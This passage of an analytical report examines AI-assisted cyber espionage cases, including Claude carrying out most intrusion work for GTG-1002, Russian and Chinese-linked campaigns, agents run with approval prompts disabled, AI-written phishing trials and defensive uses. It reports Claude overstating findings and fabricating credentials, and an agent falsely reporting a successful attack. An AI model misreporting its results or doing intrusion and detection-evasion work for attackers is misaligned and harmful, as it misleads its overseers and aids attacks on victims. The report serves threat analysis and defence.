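3. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems they opened. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.
4. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A person approved what to take.

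Claude kept notes throughout, so an operation could resume days later without anyone reconstructing the earlier work. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions. That would fit an organisation in which one team breaks in and others do the long-term spying.

The group relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers use. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the group used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. In Anthropic's view, the campaign stood out because the group used an agent to coordinate those techniques.

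Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company did not publish an error rate.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the intrusions and that people did the rest. It cited the pace of the activity and the number and pattern of requests as evidence, but did not show a calculation. The company's timings for two parts of the operation allow a rough check of the estimate.

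In the first example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time is smallest if the shortest review went with the longest run, and largest if the longest review went with the shortest run:

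breaking in: from 2 / (2 + 240) ≈ 1% to 10 / (10 + 60) ≈ 14%

database: from 5 / (5 + 360) ≈ 1% to 20 / (20 + 120) ≈ 14%

At the middle of each range, people accounted for about 4% of the time spent breaking in and 5% of the time spent on the database. Their share of the time in these examples was probably lower than Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20%. Either people did more in other parts of the campaign, or Anthropic's figure measures something other than time.

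The timings also leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 30 targets required 10 hours of work from Claude and half an hour from a person. People would account for 15 of 315 hours, or about 5%. If people had also spent 300 hours building the framework, their share would be 315 of 615 hours, or about 51%. If the group then reused the framework until it had reached 300 targets in total, the human share would fall to about 13%.

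Time is also a poor measure of effort, because an hour of Claude's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. An agent can read a large database in minutes or spend an hour waiting for a slow scan. Klein thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If a single operator did it with Claude, that person supplied about a tenth of the labour, which is close to Anthropic's figure. However, Anthropic did not report how many operators there were or whether it reached its figure this way.

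Neither measure captures how important each contribution was. Anthropic estimated that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. Suppose that an intrusion has five stages and that an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If every stage depends on the one before, the chance of getting through all five is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Now suppose that a person reviews each stage, always notices a failure, and sends the agent back for one more attempt with the same chance of success. Each stage now succeeds 96% of the time, because both attempts have to fail:

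(1 − 0.2²)⁵ ≈ 82%

A few minutes of review would have more than doubled the chance of success, even though the agent did nearly all the work. Real reviewers miss errors, and an agent may repeat a mistake, so the benefit would usually be smaller. The invented credentials suggest that review still helped considerably.

### Corrections, critics and replies

In its public summary, Anthropic first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. It corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic argued in its full report that the pace proved the use of an autonomous model. The pace does rule out a person typing each request, but an ordinary script can work just as fast. It is therefore evidence of automation, but only the content of the requests can show which decisions Claude made.

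Some accounts also made the campaign sound more successful than it was. CyberScoop wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets. The MITRE ATT&CK entry lists the techniques as taking place "at approximately 30 entities", which could give the same impression. The entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

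The main criticism was that outsiders could not check the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders search their networks for an attacker. He also said the techniques were standard and defenders already had ways to detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. This may have helped those organisations, but it did not let anyone else test Anthropic's conclusions. The Stack contrasted the report with Volexity's account of UTA0388, which came with published indicators.

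Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's estimate of four to six decision points is a partial answer to the question about human intervention. The other two questions remain open, and they matter more for judging whether Claude did something existing automated tools could not.

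Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why the models give attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's percentage is Claude's share of the work, which would be the same if Claude had refused half of the requests and the operators had kept trying. Anthropic did not report how often Claude refused.

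Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open-source AI models regulated out of existence. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in this debate, as did Meta, which had released its own models for anyone to download. But Anthropic also published details that made the attack look less impressive, including Claude's errors and the small number of successful intrusions.

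The attribution to China rests mostly on evidence that Anthropic has not released. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These hours also suggest that the system needed people present, since an unattended one could have worked all weekend. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and independent agencies had not confirmed it, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic expressed high confidence in 2025, but its September 2026 report calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

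Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Later cases make this explanation seem less likely, because other Chinese-speaking operators, including GTG-10007, also used Claude or Claude Code. They may simply have thought it was the best tool available.

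### GTG-20006: Ukraine and its drone makers

The Russian case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a wider range of operations. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that GTG-20006 targeted, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The true number is probably higher, since the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

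Drone technology was another recurring target. The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking the software apart and recovered the system's design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. This technical information could be more useful than the emails to a country at war with Ukraine.

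The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used their systems to direct guests to malware. It could pick out officials and drone manufacturers connected with Ukraine by combining hotel guest records with data from the guests' devices. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian.

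The group also breached a government technology authority in North Africa, which does not fit the focus on Ukraine. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic does not explain why. Identity records could help a spy agency find or impersonate people, but the group may also have taken them because they were easy to reach.

The operation used AI at every stage. Agents compiled lists of targets, registered phishing websites, sent the emails and watched for successful compromises, while people stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and reworked it if they had. Inside victims' networks, AI ran commands and moved between systems under the operators' direction, so the intrusions needed more supervision than the phishing and malware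 upkeep, which ran almost unattended. Anthropic published no percentages or timings for this case, so it is unclear whether people did a smaller share of the work than in GTG-1002.

The company says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's SVR. Russia's embassy in Washington did not immediately answer questions about the case, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

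A second company's report supports part of the case. On July 31, 2026, more than a month before Anthropic's report, Microsoft (2026) described the hotel Wi-Fi campaign and attributed it to a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, citing similarities to another part of the group in technique and choice of victims. Microsoft had also seen AI used to support "a significant portion" of the operations. It can observe attacks on its customers' accounts and devices, so it had evidence that Anthropic lacked.

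The two accounts are not fully independent, however. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, and Anthropic then relied on public reporting for its link to Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's account also does not cover the theft of the drone software, the WhatsApp takeovers or the North African records, so Anthropic is the only source for those claims. The intended targets of the hotel campaign are also uncertain. The security company ReliaQuest, which had reported on part of the activity a week earlier, thought the aim was to get into business travellers' accounts. Both readings could be right if the operators collected data from every guest and followed up only on those who interested them.

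### Hunt.io's finds on attackers' servers

Hunt.io's evidence comes from files that operators left exposed on their own servers. Its *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes the operation behind the 13 servers in Hong Kong. The operators scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in ten countries. They broke into a Thai government system and took employees' names, national ID numbers and positions. They also broke into an Afghan government system that held complaints from citizens. Hunt.io points out that such complaints could give a foreign state early warning of unrest.

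The summary of findings also lists government systems in Taiwan as exploited, but the detailed account describes successful attacks on only two companies there, a chemical manufacturer and a maker of telecoms equipment. In the United States, the operators scanned some systems and prepared imitations of two local government websites, but Hunt.io found no break-ins.

Claude Code ran the commands and maintained the sessions, while DeepSeek's model did the reasoning and wrote scripts. It is unclear how much Anthropic's models contributed, because Claude Code normally sends its requests to Claude but can work with other models. The operators may have used it with DeepSeek's model instead.

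The models reworked failed attacks and refined phishing pages for several targets, but test entries in the Thai database indicated that a person had worked in it directly. Hunt.io does not describe any points where a person had to approve the models' actions, so the operation fits somewhere between a person directing each step and the models running stages alone. The firm considers the activity consistent with attackers based in China but does not name a group.

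*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (Hunt.io, September 2026) describes a separate campaign that used different servers and tools. The operator had built SecFlow, a framework that turned short objectives into tasks for specialised agents and could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The targets included the archives of the Kuomintang, a major political party in Taiwan, and Indonesia's foreign ministry. The campaign's files included a tool for controlling a backdoor at an address belonging to the ministry.

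Hunt.io lists a district government in Beijing, a Chinese education platform and a university's campus-card system as confirmed compromises, but not the party archives or the ministry. The operator obtained 822 account records and some health documents from the district government. As with GTG-10007, confirmed victims in China make it harder to treat the campaign as Chinese state espionage, and Hunt.io does not call it that.

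SecFlow also shows how one mistake can spread when agents share their notes. An agent reported, without adequate evidence, that an attack had worked. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the framework kept giving agents tasks that assumed success. Its instructions required reproducible results before an agent accepted a finding, but written rules were evidently not enough. A person reading the failed tests could have stopped the work much earlier.

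A third case, which Hunt.io had published with the security researcher Bob Diachenko, comes closer to the top of the scale. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an operator who used Hermes, a freely available agent, with its requests for human approval switched off. The agent looked for ways to gain more control of the ministry's machines and listed files connected with the office of the ministry's most senior civil servant. Hunt.io found no evidence that any files had left the network, and it could not establish how the operator first got in.

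The agent may not have been unattended. With approval requests switched off, it didn't have to wait for permission, but a person could still have been watching. The operator also appears from the logs to have told the agent which folder to search. The logs record only five of the agent's actions, all scans and file listings, so they do not show that it planned or completed an intrusion alone.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent found targets, obtained tools and began attacks without human intervention. The attacker ran DeepSeek through Hermes and sent it instructions over the messaging service Telegram. However, the attacker manually carried out the attacks that had confirmed impact.

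### What people kept for themselves

| Case | What AI did | What people kept | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Found and exploited flaws, tested credentials, sorted stolen data | Choosing targets, approving break-ins and thefts | Running stages alone |
| GTG-20006 | Ran phishing, maintained malware, extracted data | Directing work inside networks, adjusting workflows | Mixed, from step-by-step direction to nearly unattended |
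| Claude Code and DeepSeek operators | Wrote and revised attacks, built phishing pages | Some direct work in victims' systems | Between step-by-step direction and running stages alone |
| SecFlow operator | Scanned, attacked, collected data and wrote reports | Setting objectives | Running stages alone, with little sign of approval points |
| Hermes operator in Thailand | Scanned machines and listed files | Choosing at least some of the tasks | Unattended within a task |
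| Unit 42's attacker | Found targets and began attacks | The manual attacks that had confirmed impact | Unattended attempts |

None of these agents is known to have chosen a target, broken in and stolen data without human help. The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. According to Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*, it found no reported attack that was autonomous from end to end, but at least one real incident in which people intervened "only at critical decision points".

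According to TechInformed, researchers had seen agents run irrelevant commands, lose track of what they had already done and fail to recover from simple errors. Models have improved a lot since then, so these faults are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a newer model. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used the company's most capable models.

People may also have chosen to keep some decisions for themselves. Choosing a target takes little time and depends on knowing what a government wants to learn. Approving each break-in lets an experienced operator stop a clumsy attack that could expose months of work. A spy who needs access to one particular ministry has more to lose from such a mistake than a criminal scanning thousands of companies.

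Most of the delay from these approvals probably comes from waiting for an operator to be available. GTG-1002's operators needed 2 to 20 minutes for each review in Anthropic's examples, but they mostly worked office hours. If an agent finished a stage just after 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody was on call, it would have waited about 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, for approval. A group in a hurry could save much more time by removing the approval than by using a faster model.

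## How much difference AI makes to attackers

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would without it. Attackers who use AI can still fail, and when they succeed, AI may have made little difference.

Evidence of use is now easy to find. Woollacott (2026), in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, reported Google researchers' view that every hacking group probably uses AI in some way. Evidence of success is scarcer, and evidence of uplift is scarcer still, because it requires a comparison:

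uplift = result with AI − result without AI

The uplift from AI is the difference between what an attacker achieves with it and what the same attacker would have achieved without it, against the same targets over the same period. Investigators can observe only one of these results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group using AI breaks into 12 ministries in a year. The uplift is 2 if the group would have broken into 10 without AI, but 9 if it would have broken into only 3. Even an investigator who knew everything about the 12 break-ins could not tell from them which figure is right.

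AI's share of the work does not measure uplift. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in GTG-1002's intrusions. If the operators could have broken into the same handful of organisations by hand, AI would have saved them a lot of labour but would not have increased the number of victims. Uplift can also be negative. APT36's AI-written password stealer could not send anything to its operators, and GTG-1002's operators had to check results that Claude had made up.

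### Speed, scale and depth

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. The report looks at three aspects of uplift, which are roughly how fast an attacker works (speed), how many victims they can handle (scale), and how far their abilities extend (depth).

Case reports give the best evidence on speed, because an AI developer's logs record when each step happened. Anthropic describes criminals, probably affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used AI to go from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic does not estimate how long they would have taken without AI, and a skilled intruder with the right credential might also have needed only an afternoon.

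Victim counts are another measure, but they may reflect the choice of target more than the use of AI. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anyone who breaks into such a supplier can reach many customers at once, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were already stealing and reselling data this way before AI.

Depth is the hardest to judge from a case report because it depends on what the attackers could have done without AI. GTG-20006 used AI to take apart a stolen drone vision system in several days. If the group had its own drone engineers, AI may only have saved it time. Otherwise, it might not have been able to do the work without AI. The strongest published evidence of depth concerns the North Korean IT workers who, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have passed technical interviews without AI, though this is also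 an estimate.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Phishing is easier to study than a whole intrusion, because researchers can send different emails to similar people and count the clicks. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and learned only afterwards that the emails were phishing.

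The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. The control group got an ordinary spam email, toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked on the link. Human experts wrote the second group's email, and 54% clicked. For the third group, an automated tool researched each person online and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them a personal email, and 54% clicked. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but a person could correct them before they were sent, and 56% clicked.

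Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI performed on par with human experts. But each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference between two of these rates is about 28 percentage points, and the trial could have missed a large difference in either direction. The experts also wrote a single email, about interdisciplinary research jobs, for their whole group. The trial therefore compared personalized emails from a model with a good mass email from people, and didn't test the model against an expert who wrote to each participant individually.

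The savings in time are clearer. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per target when they did the same work by hand for four people. The automated tool took none of their time and cost about four cents per email. They calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, assuming each successful attack earns $136. Even under their most favourable assumptions, an attacker would need about 2,900 targets to recover the cost of building the tool. Attacks on that scale suit a thief much better than the China-linked group TA419, which wrote to fewer than ten AI policy experts.

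*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a later journal article on the same trial, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

A much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), gave a different result. The researchers emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory phishing training. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on about half of them. Small, freely available models running on the researchers' own hardware used this information to write personalized emails to 3,310 people. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Most of the others received a generic email, either a survey invitation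 written by GPT-4o or a password-reset message written by a person.

| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues: clicked | Czybik and colleagues: clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by AI and checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by an expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |

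The human expert did more than twice as well as the AI, and with 99 delivered emails the gap is too large to be chance. Czybik and colleagues instead emphasise that personalised AI emails had almost triple the click rate of generic ones. This probably overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the generic emails went mainly to employees with no public information about them, who may differ from the rest in other ways.

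A fairer comparison is with the generic emails the researchers sent to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information available about them. About 7% clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with those rates, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

Personalisation helped least with the people who had the most public information about them. In that group, 6.3% clicked on the personalised AI emails, compared with 5.6% for the generic AI email and 5.3% for the human-written one. The researchers found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and used fewer specific details. Officials and policy experts often have long public records, so this weakness would matter to spies, though a better model might not have it.

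Neither trial shows what current models can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the models in the German trial were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Czybik and colleagues also tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers and found that it wrote better profiles than their own models, so they regard their 10% as a lower bound.

Click rates from different trials are also hard to compare because they depend heavily on the emails' themes. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an earlier experiment in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 students. A threat about course registration had a click rate of 37.3%, against an average of 13.3% across all the emails. Choosing a better theme made at least as much difference there as AI personalisation did in Germany.

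### Participants and espionage targets

The people in Heiding's trial had signed up for emails and told the researchers their university and field of study, and many were probably looking for the kind of research post on offer. This made them easier to research and more likely to click than an official who had not signed up. The German employees were more like real targets because they had not individually consented and could not opt out. But their university trains them regularly, and a briefing a week earlier had warned them to expect phishing, so they may have been more careful than usual.

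The German researchers also arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through. Spies have to get past the filter, but they can spend weeks on one person, write several times before sending a link, and try again if they fail. Even after a click, the victim may close the fake sign-in page or be protected by a passkey.

Ethical rules make it difficult to study how realistic targets respond to phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study that showed AI-written emails to one group and real spear-phishing emails to another, then asked how suspicious each email looked. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not send the AI-written emails to their intended targets. Suspicion ratings are useful for comparing texts, but people judging an email for a study pay more attention than someone clearing an inbox.

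The German click rates can still show why AI might matter less to a spy than to a thief. If ten targets each have a 24% chance of clicking on a human-written email and a 10% chance of clicking on an AI-written one, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is:

human: 1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 94%

AI: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Writing the ten human emails takes 70 minutes, at seven minutes each. A spy with only ten targets would save about an hour by using AI but be much more likely to fail. An attacker who could write to 26 people would have the same 94% chance of success with AI emails, for almost no effort. AI's advantage in these trials was that it could write to many people with little effort, though real officials may click less often than university employees, and a better model would narrow the gap between AI and human emails.

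### Models as phishing detectors

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise phishing. In their larger test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 381 emails and flagged 97.25% of the 363 that were phishing. The ten it missed were all among the 53 everyday phishing emails the researchers had taken from online databases. It caught every phishing email that an AI or a human expert had written for the study.

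Claude did not wrongly flag any legitimate email, but there were only 18 of these. A detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in 20 would still have about a 40% chance of passing such a test:

0.95¹⁸ ≈ 40%

In a ministry that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, the same detector would raise 500 false alarms, and staff would soon ignore it. The test also had far more phishing than a normal inbox. Most of that phishing came from a single tool using the same instructions, so the emails may have shared features that made them easier to spot.

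The German university's commercial filter did far worse, flagging only 1 of 3,949 phishing emails when the researchers tested it. They did not test a language model on the same emails. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, and Czybik and colleagues think the sender names in their own campaign could also have revealed it as phishing. A detector that relies on the sender would be less useful against a spy who writes from the hacked account of the target's colleague.

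### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published dataset on real misuse comes from the accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 of them. It compared each account's activity with MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques and recorded 13,873 matches.

Most of the misuse was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving between systems inside a victim's network. The low share doesn't mean that AI is of little use inside networks, because an attacker has to break in before needing that kind of help, and many of the people who wrote malware may never have got that far.

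Use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues do not specify whether they mean percent or percentage points. If 30% of accounts had sought help with phishing in the first half, the first reading would leave 27.4% in the second half and the other would leave 21.4%. The report uses "percentage points" elsewhere, which suggests that this figure is a relative fall.

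Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) takes the decline and an 8.9% rise in searches for user accounts inside victims' systems as a sign that attackers are using AI later in their operations. Attackers may instead have moved their phishing to other models, since almost any model can write an email. Anthropic's investigators may also have become better at finding intrusions, or more likely to record them in detail. If total misuse grew, a smaller share for phishing could still mean more phishing emails.

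The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. The score adds together how threatening the attacker seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues designed the score to make dangerous activity stand out early, and they state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The rise therefore does not show that attackers achieved more.

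One finding comes closer to showing that AI made attackers more capable. The least skilled attackers used almost as many techniques on average (about 16) as the most skilled (about 20), so AI may have let beginners attempt things that only experts used to do. But the study has no comparable figures from before these attackers had AI, and attackers who asked a model for help with a technique may not have carried it out successfully.

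Of the 832 accounts Anthropic analysed, 67.3% sought malware. The share among state-linked groups could be quite different, because the accounts belonged to many kinds of attackers and the published figures do not separate spies from criminals. Anthropic also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

### What developers cannot see

Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable groups are doing. Even on a developer's own service, attackers can hide who they are. In May 2026, Google described a trade in anonymous access to its own and other companies' models through intermediaries and automatically registered accounts.

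AI developers cannot see what attackers do with models they run on their own computers. Genians claimed in August 2026 that Kimsuky runs models this way, which is uncorroborated but technically plausible. In the German phishing trial, the researchers assumed an attacker who avoids online services for secrecy, and a single graphics card was enough to write emails to thousands of people. If Kimsuky has moved most of its work to such models, it would appear to AI developers to be using less AI than before.

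The average attacker probably benefits less from AI than the groups in Anthropic's September report, which covered only the most notable and novel cases.

Some of the wording also helps to sell products. On November 16, 2026, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promoted a Google product that uses Gemini to defend against them. But commercial interest does not always favor such claims, because an AI developer benefits if its models seem powerful but not if they seem to be helping spies.

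### Google's changing assessment

Google's wording has become much stronger over a series of reports on how attackers use AI. In November 2025, it reported a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive. But three months later, Google wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed groups or influence operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

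These two judgements are compatible, because the first was about malware that queries AI models and the second was about whether anything had changed the overall threat. In February Google still called such malware experimental. The two reports therefore differed in tone mostly because Google put a different question first in each.

In May 2026, Google described a move towards "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers and reported important new findings. It had found the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI, though the attackers were criminals and Google may have stopped them before they used it. A suspected Chinese group had used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company. The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

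Google thought APT45's collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". This is plausible because, although a script can run thousands of tests, someone normally has to read about each flaw and adapt the exploit. Google does not report how many working exploits the group obtained or whether it used any of them against a victim.

Google's May report did not contradict its February one, because "industrial-scale" describes how much attackers use AI and "breakthrough" describes what AI allows them to do. Google repeated in May that influence operations had made no breakthrough, but the report's summary does not include the same statement about espionage groups. Readers could easily take that omission as a change of mind. It would have been clearer if Google had again addressed whether espionage groups had made a breakthrough.

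*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises the main finding of Google's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, as a shift from basic prompting to more autonomous use in live operations, which gives defenders less time to respond. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) emphasises weaker attackers. Reach is a matter of scale, however, and a criminal who can scan as many networks as an intelligence service cannot necessarily get into the same ones or stay hidden inside them for a year. In November, Google announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

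Both attackers' use of AI and Google's framing of it changed over this period. The growth in autonomy is real. Besides Google's reporting, Anthropic and Hunt.io found agents carrying out large parts of intrusions. But Google also moved from asking whether AI had transformed the threat to describing who was using it, how widely, and with how much autonomy. Its stronger wording since February is good evidence that attackers are using AI more and with greater autonomy, but weaker evidence that AI makes them more capable, because none of these judgements includes a comparison with what the same groups achieved before.

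### Data that would measure uplift

The most direct way to measure the difference is an experiment. Researchers could give security professionals a realistic test network, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and measure how many got in, how long they took and how far they got. Including beginners would show whether AI helps them more than it helps experts. The experiment would measure all three of Anthropic's aspects of uplift, but a test network usually has no defenders who notice the attack and respond.

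Measuring uplift in real operations would require following the same groups over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group had 10 victims in the year before it adopted AI and 30 in the year after. Similar groups that did not adopt AI went from 10 to 18 over the same period, perhaps because someone had discovered a serious flaw in popular software. The estimated uplift is:

(30 − 10) − (18 − 10) = 12

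Looking only at the first group would have given 20. This method needs groups that do not use AI, and there may be none left if Google's researchers are right that everyone now does. Researchers could instead compare groups that adopted AI agents early with those that adopted them late.

Developers and security firms could make such comparisons easier by publishing more of the numbers they already have. Developers could report how many banned accounts they tie to states, how often their models refused, and how often the models' output was wrong. Security firms often know how long an intruder took to steal data after breaking in, and could report whether that time is falling for particular groups. Both would need to include failed operations, because successes alone would make any tool look effective.

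When a developer closes a group's accounts, security firms could also check whether the group sends fewer lures, works more slowly inside networks or makes more mistakes in the following weeks. A clear slowdown would suggest that the model had been making a real difference. A quick recovery would be harder to interpret, because the group might have switched to a competitor's model.

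## What defenders do with the same tools

Defenders use AI for much the same work as attackers, so AI can increase what they achieve as well. A model that sorts stolen files for a spy can also sort the traces of the theft for an investigator. Four defensive tasks have close offensive counterparts:

| Defenders' task | Attackers' counterpart | What goes into the model | What the model does | What a person still has to check |
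|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a campaign | Testing whether security products notice their malware | Emails, files and network records | Flags unusual items | Whether the alarm is real, and who else received the lure |
| Analysing evidence | Sorting stolen data by intelligence value | Logs, malware and recovered files | Summarises them and suggests connections | Whether the original records support each conclusion |
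| Finding flaws | Looking for flaws to break in through | A program's code | Suggests flaws and tries to trigger them | Whether a flaw is real, new and serious |
| Repairing flaws | Studying repairs to learn what was wrong | The code and a description of the flaw | Writes a corrected version | Whether the repair removes the cause and breaks nothing else |

### Spotting a campaign

In mid-January 2026, an AI agent at the Israeli security firm Dream flagged an archive that did not match known harmless files. Dream's *PlugX Diplomacy* reports that further investigation found related files with the same delivery method and malware, disguised as diplomatic papers, including a note on Kosovo's elections and a report on a US partnership with Adriatic countries. Opening one installed a version of PlugX, a spying program long associated with Chinese state-aligned groups. Dream attributed the campaign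 to Mustang Panda because the malware, delivery method and infrastructure matched public reporting on the group.

Axios' *Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings* reports that the campaign targeted officials who work on diplomacy, elections and international coordination. Shalev Hulio, Dream's chief executive, told Axios that this was the first known case of an AI agent detecting a China-linked espionage campaign. Hulio has a commercial interest in that claim, and outsiders can't easily check it because security firms don't always disclose which tool first detected a campaign. Dream says the agent flagged one archive but doesn't say how much of the later investigation people did.

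The alarm came too late for some of the targets. Dates in the files suggest the attackers prepared the earliest lure on December 22 and the latest on January 15, so the campaign had probably been running for about three weeks. Hulio said the campaign had infected "a lot of people", but Dream did not know who or how many.

Dream also does not report how many harmless files its agent flagged, and the trial of Claude as a phishing detector left the same question largely open. In a hypothetical case, an agent examines a million archives a month, four of them malicious. If it catches all four but also flags one in 10,000 harmless archives, analysts get about 100 false alarms along with four correct alerts.

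Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped a bank with early access detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. An attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. It is unclear from this account whether the bank's ordinary checks would have caught the transfer without the model.

### Analysing the evidence

In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers and Anthropic both used Claude to read large amounts of data. The attackers had it sort stolen databases, and Anthropic used it "extensively" to analyse the data from its ten-day investigation. Anthropic has not published which tasks it gave Claude, how much time this saved or how many of Claude's mistakes the investigators caught.

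Mistakes are a concern for defenders too, because Claude gave the attackers credentials that did not work. An attacker can discover a bad password by trying it, but an investigator has no such quick test for a false connection between two accounts. That error could lead the investigator to warn an organisation that nobody attacked or accuse the wrong group. The person in charge therefore has to check the original records, which is much easier if the model cites the record behind each conclusion.

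Investigators also need to be more thorough than spies, who can miss most of what is in a stolen database and still find a valuable document. If an investigator misses one of several implants, the intruder still has access. A model could still save analysts a lot of time with malware like APT36's daily variants.

### Finding flaws

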